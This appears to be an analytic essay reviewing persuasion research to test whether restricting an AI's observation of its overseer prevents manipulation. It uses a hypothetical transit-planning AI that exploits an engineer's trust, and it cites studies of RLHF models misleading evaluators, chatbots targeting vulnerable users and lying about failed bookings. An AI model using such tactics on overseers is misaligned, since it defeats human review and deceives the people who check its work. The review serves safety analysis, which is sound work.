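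The experiments are most relevant to the parts of the engineer's job that involve many quick judgements with little checking, such as choosing between dozens of similar route layouts. They also suggest how a system could exploit a reviewer's trust over a longer period. The investment adversary behaved well only until people relied on it, and a transit-planning system could submit sound plans only until the engineer began to skim them. It would time the change better if it could see how long the engineer spent on each plan, but it could also guess from general knowledge that most reviewers relax after a year without problems.

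## Fixed messages compared with conversation

Unlike the programs in the choice experiments, which could only move rewards around, a language model can make arguments. Several research groups have tested whether it persuades people better when it can also read and answer their replies.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, with nearly 77,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a message. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved it by 3.6 points more, or 52%.

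A short text therefore had about 70% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5. Similarly, in the Choice Engineering Competition, a fixed schedule had roughly three-quarters of the influence of an adaptive one. The gap between text and conversation is smaller than Rosenberg's contrast between buckshot and heat-seeking missiles suggests. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

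### Experiments that found little or no difference

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against Americans' views on immigration in one experiment and on school education in another, each with more than 1,800 participants. Some participants read a generic message, some read a message tailored to their survey answers, and some had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly. The core arguments were much the same in all three conditions, and the effects were similar, mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points.

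Another group had a six-turn "motivational interview" with GPT-4, using a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 offered no information or arguments and worked only with what participants told it. This approach depended most on people's responses, but it was often the least persuasive and did not significantly change attitudes to immigration.

These results conflict less with the British ones than they seem to. The 41% to 52% advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation would add only 1 to 2 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, and Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. Their results can therefore rule out a large advantage for conversation, but perhaps not one of the same proportion.

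Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran a much smaller experiment in Hebrew. Participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Then 50 of them discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on the messaging app Telegram, while another 50 read a paragraph from the bot on each question. Those who talked to the bot changed 19.2% of their answers and those who only read changed 18.4%, a difference of two answers out of 250 in each group. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without hearing a partner's views in between, so it doesn't show how many answers people would have changed anyway.

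*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving every group the same arguments. The participants had all taken a side on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants, and the aim was to move them towards the middle. One group read a list of arguments, another talked to GPT-4o, which had the same list, and a third talked to a person who had the list and could earn a dollar for changing the participant's mind. The readers moved furthest on average, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the study could have missed a small advantage for conversation.

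A persuader can make people feel heard without changing their minds more. Walter's participants enjoyed talking to the AI more than reading, and felt that it dealt better with their individual concerns, but neither feeling predicted a change of opinion once Walter accounted for how much people had learned and how far they trusted the source. People's impressions also differed from the measured effect in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and Chockkalingam, 2026). People who played a text-based game thought they had learned less than people who read an essay, yet they remembered more facts.

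The comparison most relevant to the role of observation involves conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain what convinced them. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory, either in a conversation (336 believers) or in a single message written for the reader (364 believers). The single message was not substantially less persuasive than the conversation.

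That message was specific to the participant, because the model had read their reasons before writing it. The experiment therefore suggests that a persuader who already knows why someone believes something may gain little from hearing their replies, but it doesn't suggest that the persuader could have succeeded without knowing those reasons. A transit-planning system might find an engineer's reasons in the written request for a plan, or in the record of an earlier rejection.

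Costello and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI was still effective when participants knew it wanted to change their minds, when the exchange took the form of a debate, and when its replies were half as long. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the model to persuade people without evidence or arguments.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how persuasive AI is relative to humans, and found no significant difference in this between eight experimental conditions with one-shot messages and four with interactive exchanges. If conversation helps human and AI persuaders equally, its benefit would not show up in this measure.

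### A conversation contains more than feedback

Even where conversation does better, adjustment to a person's responses may not be the reason. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with short messages averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The conversations therefore gave the model room for more facts and held people's attention for longer. People also had to put their own views into words.

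The extra facts probably explain part of the advantage. Across the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need 12 more such claims than a fixed message to account for GPT-4.5's entire 3.6-point advantage in conversation. But with most strategies, even the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 in a whole conversation, and a 200-word message contains some too. Time, attention and adjustment to the person could all have contributed to the rest.

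Later experiments changed the amount of text but kept the feedback loop. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and earned bonuses for persuading people, but the AI was still more persuasive. 43 of the debaters then practised against it with a tool that showed what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points after this practice.

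The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' replies had originally averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the experimenters held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its effect on opinion fell from about 14 points to about 10, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

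The slower AI still read each reply before writing the next message, and its conversations had almost as many turns as before. So an AI can lose nearly a third of its influence while keeping full access to people's responses. This is an imperfect test of volume, because a 55-word reply also leaves less room to respond to what the person just said. Costello and colleagues found no substantial loss when they halved the length of replies, but this experiment cut them by about four-fifths.

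Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, a system that cannot observe which argument works can partly compensate by including all of them. In the earlier example of two reports about a transit plan, the system did better by sending both than by getting one fairly reliable cue about the engineer and sending only the matching report.

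The people in these experiments were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An engineer has more ways to check a claim, but would still need longer to check 37 claims than 12.

The AI also did better at raising money in another of the experiments, where people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The fundraisers could also adapt to each person, so being able to adapt is not enough to make a persuader as effective as the AI.

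Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Such fading would help the transit office less, since the city may start building soon after the engineer signs.

Conversation experiments could also understate the value of feedback, because today's models may make little use of it. A persuader trained to read people closely might gain more from their replies. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated thousands of conversations between five language models and users with 15 response styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The models' mix of persuasive techniques stayed largely the same across styles, although venting drew more encouragement. Appeals to logic were always the most common.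 However, the simulated users had no real opinions to change, and a model can answer a specific objection without switching technique.

### Reading someone else's conversation

A comparison that psychologists call a yoked control could separate the effect of adjusting messages to a person's replies from the other effects of a conversation. Suppose Ana discusses bus fares with an AI system that is trying to change her mind. Ben, who holds the same view for the same reasons, reads the messages the system sent Ana, which it chose in response to her replies rather than his.

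Ben also differs from Ana in that he only reads, while she writes too. A third person, Carla, could type replies but receive the messages the system had written for Ana. Comparing Ana with Carla would show the effect of adjusting messages to the person's replies, and comparing Carla with Ben would show the effect of taking part.

Suppose that a 200-word message moves opinion by 7 points, and that Ben moves by 9, Carla by 9.5 and Ana by 10.5. Conversation would then move opinion 3.5 points more than the short message. Of that difference, 2 points would come from the longer text and the time spent on it, 0.5 from taking part, and 1 from adjustment. Someone who compared only the short message with the conversation would attribute a third of the total effect to feedback, when its real share was about a tenth.

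The main difficulty is that Carla may notice that the replies don't fit. If she asks about night buses and gets an answer about student discounts, she may stop trusting the system, which would make adjustment look more valuable than it is. Experimenters could reduce the problem by choosing topics on which most people raise the same few objections. Garfinkel's participants found good advice in random yes-or-no answers, which suggests that people can be quite forgiving of replies that don't fit.

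The comparison also depends on Ana and Ben starting with the same reasons. If the experimenters paired people at random, Ana's conversation would suit her better than it suited Ben from the first message, and the comparison would mix the effect of facts known in advance with the effect of feedback.

No published experiment on AI persuasion appears to have used this control. Two come close: Walter held the arguments constant, and Costello and colleagues gave the model the same kind of information about each person before a message or a conversation. Conversation had no clear advantage in either case. If this pattern holds, a conversation's advantage over a short text comes mostly from its content.

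This would weaken a plan to protect overseers by restricting observation. A transit-planning system that never sees the engineer's reactions isn't limited to 200 words and can submit a 40-page report that answers every objection engineers commonly raise. Limiting the length of reports, or the number of claims the engineer must check before a deadline, might then help as much as cutting off feedback.

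### Persuasion in shopping

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book to receive after the experiment. The experimenters had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have chosen one about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how well participants identified the promoted books, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

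| Condition | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search–Placement | Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat–Placement | First in a chatbot's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat–Persuasion | Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat–Persuasion, Explicit | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
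| Chat–Persuasion, Subtle | Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The chatbot in the Chat–Placement condition could read everything a shopper typed, but it had no instruction to use this for the sponsor. With that instruction, the share more than doubled. This fits the objection that knowledge of people becomes dangerous when a system uses it to pursue an objective, which was raised against Kumar and Garrabrant's claim about closeness in design space.

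The experiment does not measure the value of feedback, because nobody read a fixed sales pitch for the sponsored books. Feedback may well matter more here than in politics, because a fan of crime novels and a fan of gardening books need different recommendations, and a shopper usually tells the chatbot which they are. Engineers who share a checklist differ less from one another than shoppers do.

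Instructing the chatbot to be subtle roughly halved the detection score, but it also cut the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 20 percentage points. An AI system that must avoid alarming its overseer might face a similar trade-off between hiding its persuasion and making it effective. Being open with shoppers, through the warning and labels, did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

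### Posts revised for an audience

A persuader can also adapt to a crowd. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan and colleagues asked language models to write Twitter posts that would attract the most engagement. In each round, a model saw its earlier posts and how a simulated audience had responded, then tried to improve on them. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, which nobody had asked for. The models did this without further training, using only the record of earlier rounds in their instructions.

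This feedback loop taught the models what worked on an audience rather than on a particular individual. The final post could have been shown unchanged to someone who had never seen the others. A transit-planning system with a record of which reports a whole department approved could improve its reports in the same way and use the result on an engineer who joined that morning.

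## Knowing a particular person without observing their responses

Premise 3 of the argument about observation holds that a system can learn the facts it needs about a particular overseer only by observing that person's responses at run time. But a restricted system might find such facts elsewhere, such as in a record of the overseer's past decisions. How much this matters depends on how useful the facts are to a persuader who has them in advance.

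### A game of selective disclosure

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by telling the target about the proposals' effects. Each proposal increases, decreases or does not affect each of three things, which the target may like, dislike or not care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them at the start.

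In the paper's example, the proposals are policies on language models that affect the models' safety, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target would switch to A if it learned that A speeds up development, which it likes, and that C makes the models less safe. The persuader then has to stop revealing facts, because if the target also learns that B increases both speed and trust, it will choose B.

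Every round has this structure, so a persuader can't make up for knowing nothing about the target by including every argument, as a system writing a long report might. Suppose a persuader discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some. Two of the nine facts are needed and two would ruin the attempt, so

P(success) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both ruinous facts. The part in brackets is the probability that both needed facts then come up among the remaining seven. The best choice is n = 6, which succeeds only 7.5% of the time.

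In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to find this out during the conversation.

Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target. The first was a "rational bot", a program that treats what it is told as true and chooses the proposal that best fits its assigned values. It answers questions about itself truthfully but reveals nothing unless asked. The other two were people playing a role with assigned values and people acting on their own values, which a survey had measured beforehand. The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows how often they succeeded.

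| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |

### What the facts were worth

Knowing in advance what the rational bot knew and valued raised o3's success rate against it by 59 percentage points. When this information was hidden, o3 could have obtained it by asking, but it was bad at this. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game about what the bot knew or valued and disclosed 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and disclosed only 2.5 facts. In one game, o3 sent three messages arguing for a proposal because it would speed up development and raise public trust, before learning that the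 bot disliked both.

In the revealed condition, o3 had the facts it needed before the bot said anything, so it could win with a single message, without reading any reply. The 65% is therefore evidence against Premise 3. However, the game gave o3 a complete and accurate list of the bot's values and knowledge, which a personnel file would not contain.

Facts about a target help only a persuader who can work out how to use them. Human persuaders did no better against the bot when they could see its values and knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper that supplied these human results, also tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model. It persuaded the bot 78% of the time in the revealed condition but did not do significantly better than chance in the hidden one. Both models were good at choosing what to disclose once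 they understood a target, but bad at finding out what the target valued and knew.

### Persuading people almost without asking

o3 was much more successful with human targets in the hidden condition, although it asked them far fewer questions. It averaged 0.4 questions per game about what people with assigned values knew or wanted, so at least 60% of those games contained no such question. With people who had their own values, the average was 0.6. Human persuaders asked 1.6 and 1.3.

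o3 wasn't succeeding by happening to disclose the right facts. Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden games with assigned values, the bot would have chosen o3's proposal 2% of the time, whereas people chose it 51% of the time.

Some of this difference is harmless. When two proposals look equally good, the bot keeps its original preference, but a person may go along with the other player because doing so loses them nothing. Judged by the values they were assigned, people almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. An engineer who approves the system's favourite of two equally good plans hasn't been led into a mistake.

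But o3 also gave people details that were not in the game. When someone with their own values asked how an ocean energy proposal would help marine life, o3 described shielded turbines, artificial reefs and a fund that would spend 2% of revenue on restoring kelp and coral. The game had specified only the direction of each effect. The person eventually chose that proposal. An engineer would have to think to ask where the 2% came from.

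Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded partly by flooding people with information, but their own statistical check offers little support for this. The number of different facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success. In the games with assigned values, persuaders who wrote longer messages did worse, after controlling for whether the persuader was human. The samples are small, but these results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that conversations with more factual claims are more persuasive.

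### How firm the results are

The results for human targets are much less certain than those for the bot, which come from about 200 games in each condition. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the human target did not begin with the choice that best fitted their values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of the 370 with people's own values. The 94% success rate reflects 17 wins by o3 in the 18 games left after 65 were excluded, and the 43% rate comes from 23 games.

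The gap between 43% and 94% is statistically significant only when the excluded games are left out. The evidence that revealing facts helped o3 more than it helped human persuaders in this experiment is also no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. With assigned values, the rise from 51% to 66% could be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether o3 was a better persuader than people in the hidden condition, because its leads there were not significant under the planned analysis. There is stronger evidence that o3 outperformed people in the revealed condition, and that both beat chance in the hidden condition.

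So o3 could persuade people while hardly probing them. Facts supplied in advance helped it enormously against the bot and may have helped it greatly against people too, but this experiment is too small to establish the effect on people.

### Hidden does not mean unobserved

In the hidden condition, o3 still read every reply, so it was not a test of a system that observes no responses. Human targets also volunteered information that the bot would not have revealed. For example, a target might ask which option was best for the environment, revealing both a value and a gap in knowledge.

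In one role-playing game about school lunches, the target objected that proposal A would help animals and also give students more choice. This gave o3 a specific argument to answer, although it had not asked a question. It replied that too many choices lead children to waste food, and the target wrote, "I'm beginning to change my mind." Forbidding o3 to ask questions would not have stopped it from receiving and using this feedback.

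To measure how well o3 does without any observation, experimenters would have to have it send one message and get no reply, once with facts about the person and once without. MindGames did not include that comparison.

Moore and colleagues also suspect that people may be better than o3 at persuading targets who think carefully about each message, because such targets should respond more to arguments that fit their own beliefs. They haven't tested this. If they are right, o3 would be less persuasive with an attentive engineer than it was with online participants.

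### Newer models

OpenAI has released several more capable models since o3, but nobody appears to have published MindGames results for them. The closest test is in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, where Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. For example, a model can make a character wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard by letting the character see it there, sending the character out of the room and then moving the clock.

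GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, although its performance varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. All the models were worse at producing false beliefs than true ones.

The characters in this test act only when the model directs them, and their beliefs depend only on what they have witnessed. A model therefore doesn't have to draw information out of anyone, which o3 was weak at. But the results show that, at least in a very simple world, a model can plan how to give someone a false belief by controlling what they see, without observing their responses.

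### Messages written from a profile

Studies of personalized messages come closer to testing a system that has facts about a person but no feedback, because the reader cannot reply. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant, such as age, education and political affiliation, and had it write that person a message on one of four political issues. Using personal data this way is called microtargeting.

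Averaged across the issues, messages tailored to the reader's profile moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, while generic messages moved it by 6.20. The difference could be due to chance, but the profile clearly did not give GPT-4 a large advantage. Each additional fact in the profile was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring in the experiments that compared messages with conversation.

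Other studies have found a benefit from personalization. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found in research with 1,788 participants that messages written by ChatGPT to match people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than non-personalized ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a small advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. A warning may not remove that advantage, according to Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

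Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit by choosing among existing video advertisements instead of writing new ones. According to MIT News' *Study*, they showed advertisements for an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people. They used the responses to train a program that predicted which advertisement would work best on whom, then tested its choices on more than 5,000 other people. For a campaign on a single issue, choosing by one characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, did not increase the benefit.

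The program worked without observing any response from the people it targeted, but it depended on responses from thousands of others. One fact about a new person was enough for it to apply what it had learned from those responses. A system trained on many engineers' reviews might likewise need to know only whether a new engineer came from finance or operations.

The best-known result on personalization comes from live debates rather than fixed messages. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the study that Rosenberg cites, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people and gave some debaters six facts about their opponent, including age, education and political affiliation. The headline figure is an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion for GPT-4 with these facts, relative to humans without them.

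That figure combines the effect of having the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of the facts. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Human debaters were not significantly helped by having facts about their human opponents.

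### Why the results differ

How well a persuader can tailor a message depends heavily on what kind of facts it has about the person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes fitting a message to someone's background from directing it at whatever drives their decision. Demographic facts mostly allow only the first, because a model still has to guess what, for example, a 50-year-old Democrat with a degree thinks about sanctions on China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may guess wrong, or may write for an average member of the group whom few real members resemble. o3 didn't have to guess in the revealed condition, because it was given what its targets valued and what they did not know. The model in Costello and colleagues' experiment didn't have to guess either, because it had read each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory.

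By this reasoning, the engineer's age and education would be of little use to the transit system. A note that the engineer never checks transfer times would be much more dangerous, because it shows where the engineer would miss a flaw.

The measured benefit of a profile also depends on which messages are compared. Hackenburg and Margetts found that a generic message moved support for NATO by 8.37 points, significantly more than messages fitted to the reader (5.62 points) or messages written for the wrong kind of person (0.96 points). Without the generic message, the comparison would suggest that a correct profile makes a message nearly six times as effective. Profiles add less when the best general message is already strong, as Shchetkina and Berman's formula predicts.

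Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that the strongest arguments on some issues may be the same for nearly everyone. Tappin and colleagues found that the gain from targeting varied a lot between their two policies. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with critics that their result does not show that personalization is ineffective in general. They tested one model with one way of instructing it, and they expect other experiments to find advantages from personalization.

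Small effects are also easy to find in one sample and miss in another. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments in which participants read six short charity appeals and could share a 10-cent bonus among them. People or GPT-4.5 had written the appeals for a general audience, for someone of the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for someone quite different. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals that fitted the reader did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the fitted appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals.

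The second experiment used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, but reused the same AI appeals, so a better AI profile or model cannot explain the change. Readers did not rate the AI's personalized appeals as more persuasive than its generic ones in either experiment, but in both they rated AI appeals written for the wrong kind of person as less persuasive.

This penalty for a wrong profile is one reason feedback could still matter to a system that already has a file on someone. If the file says that the engineer cares mainly about cost, but the engineer has since become more concerned about accessibility, a system without feedback will keep emphasizing cost. It could avoid this risk by writing a generic report, which, judging by most of these studies, would be only slightly less persuasive.

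Average effects may also be a poor guide to the risk that one overseer is manipulated. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that studies of online campaigns have often found no average effect, though some have found effects on particular groups. A city with a single reviewer is exposed to that person's weaknesses, even if most engineers would resist manipulation.

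### Comparing facts with reactions

Few studies compare the value of facts about a person with the value of that person's responses. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) made this comparison in a simulation. Giving a language model only a user's previous response changed opinions relatively little. Giving it characteristics such as the user's religious beliefs had a stronger effect when the model took an agreeable or disagreeable stance. But the users weren't real people, and a persuader learns much more from a whole conversation than from one earlier response.

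Profiles have not helped much in conversations with real people either. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its later training or the persuasive strategy in its instructions.

A small experiment suggests that a chatbot can be more persuasive when it receives people's reactions, which no profile contains. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot also received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals and in 12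 of 46 without them. Participants also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, before they knew it was receiving them.

Both versions of the chatbot could read what people said, so the experiment measured only the value of adding another kind of feedback. The chatbot that received the additional signals also had instructions, which the other lacked, to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In a preliminary test, judges saw replies adapting to emotion in 15% of cases when a model had only the instructions, and in almost all cases when it had the signals too. The signals therefore seem to have changed what the chatbot wrote, but the experiment can't show how much of its extra influence came from them.

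## Feedback gathered before deployment or by the people around the system

People's past responses may have shaped a system that observes nobody during use. Its developers may have trained it on human ratings, or tested several versions on users and kept whichever worked best. The people who receive its outputs may also ask for several outputs and pick the one they like most. A ban on observing overseers at run time would not prevent any of this.

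### Training on ratings

Training-time feedback means human responses that shape a system before it goes into use. A standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly.

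Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

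For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's ratings of arguments on the same task, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, similar to those the students tended to write.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
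|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain it either. Many of the model's wrong programs passed every test a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

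Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against Premise 2. The model had no facts about any evaluator and received no responses from them, yet they accepted more of its mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed that paper's code and found major bugs. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain a large part of the findings. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

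Even if the training was mainly at fault, the evaluators still made mistakes. The study would then show that a badly trained model can mislead strangers, but it would provide little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Other work suggests that the effect of RLHF on deception depends on the task. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared models before and after instruction-tuning with RLHF, measuring how far their statements left a listener's beliefs from the truth. In cooperative conversations, the tuned models were up to 70% less deceptive about nutrition and up to 24% less deceptive about charity. In a conversation about housing, where deception could help a model reach its goal, deception was 32% higher after tuning in a smaller Llama 3.1 model and 235% higher in a larger one.

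*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made a Llama 3 model more likely to make positive claims regardless of the evidence. This effect was significantly stronger when the model had no information about the truth than when it had information that the truth was unfavourable. A transit plan contains many claims whose truth is unknown, such as how many people will use a new line in ten years. A system trained on approval might learn to sound confident about ridership without learning anything about the engineer who reads the forecast.

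### Learning whom to mislead

Training can also teach a system to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

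In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or smoking. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit, and other users did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

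The chatbot still needed a cue at run time to do this. In the main experiment, the cue was a stored note about each user, which might mention that the person tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. Williams and colleagues then tried other cues in tests where half of the users were vulnerable.

| What distinguished vulnerable users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Clear signs in their first message | The chatbot learned faster than with the note |
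| Subtle signs in their first message | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two turns |
| Favourite colour in the stored note | It learned faster than with the original note |
| Nothing until they replied | It behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of others |

A stored note is known in advance, and a first message is a request, not a response to anything the chatbot has done. So in three of the five versions, including the main one, the chatbot could pick out vulnerable people without interaction feedback, by checking the note or the request for what training had taught it to look for. This is further evidence against Premise 3.

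The favourite colour example shows that removing sensitive details may not make a profile safe. Liking red has no bearing on gullibility, but it happened to identify the gullible users in the training data. Similarly, a city could delete every remark about an engineer's habits but leave in a job code that can be used the same way.

Replies alone were a less reliable cue, and they would work poorly for finding vulnerable users if such users were rare. If only 2% of users were vulnerable and the chatbot's error rates stayed the same, about 13 of every 14 people it treated harmfully would be people it had mistaken for vulnerable. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the share of vulnerable users, because the chatbot loses a good rating when it guesses wrong.

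In another of their settings, the chatbot tried to book tickets or hotels with a tool that always failed, and users could not see what the tool reported. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. It needed no cue about which user it was dealing with, because no user could check. An engineer who sees only a system's summary of its simulations is in much the same position as these users.

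Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings but selected for a form of influence that the filter did not detect. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The experiments used small models and simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. With conversations of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harmful behaviour. The results show that targeting can emerge from ratings, but not how common it is with real users.

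### Screens that work on most people

A company can benefit from people's responses without training anything. It can show different versions of a web page to random groups of visitors and keep the version that sells the most. The company has then observed thousands of people, although the page itself does not monitor its visitors.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured the effect of such a page. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. Participants were offered an identity-theft protection service and believed their own money was at stake. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, mild dark patterns doubled the sign-up rate, and aggressive ones about quadrupled it.

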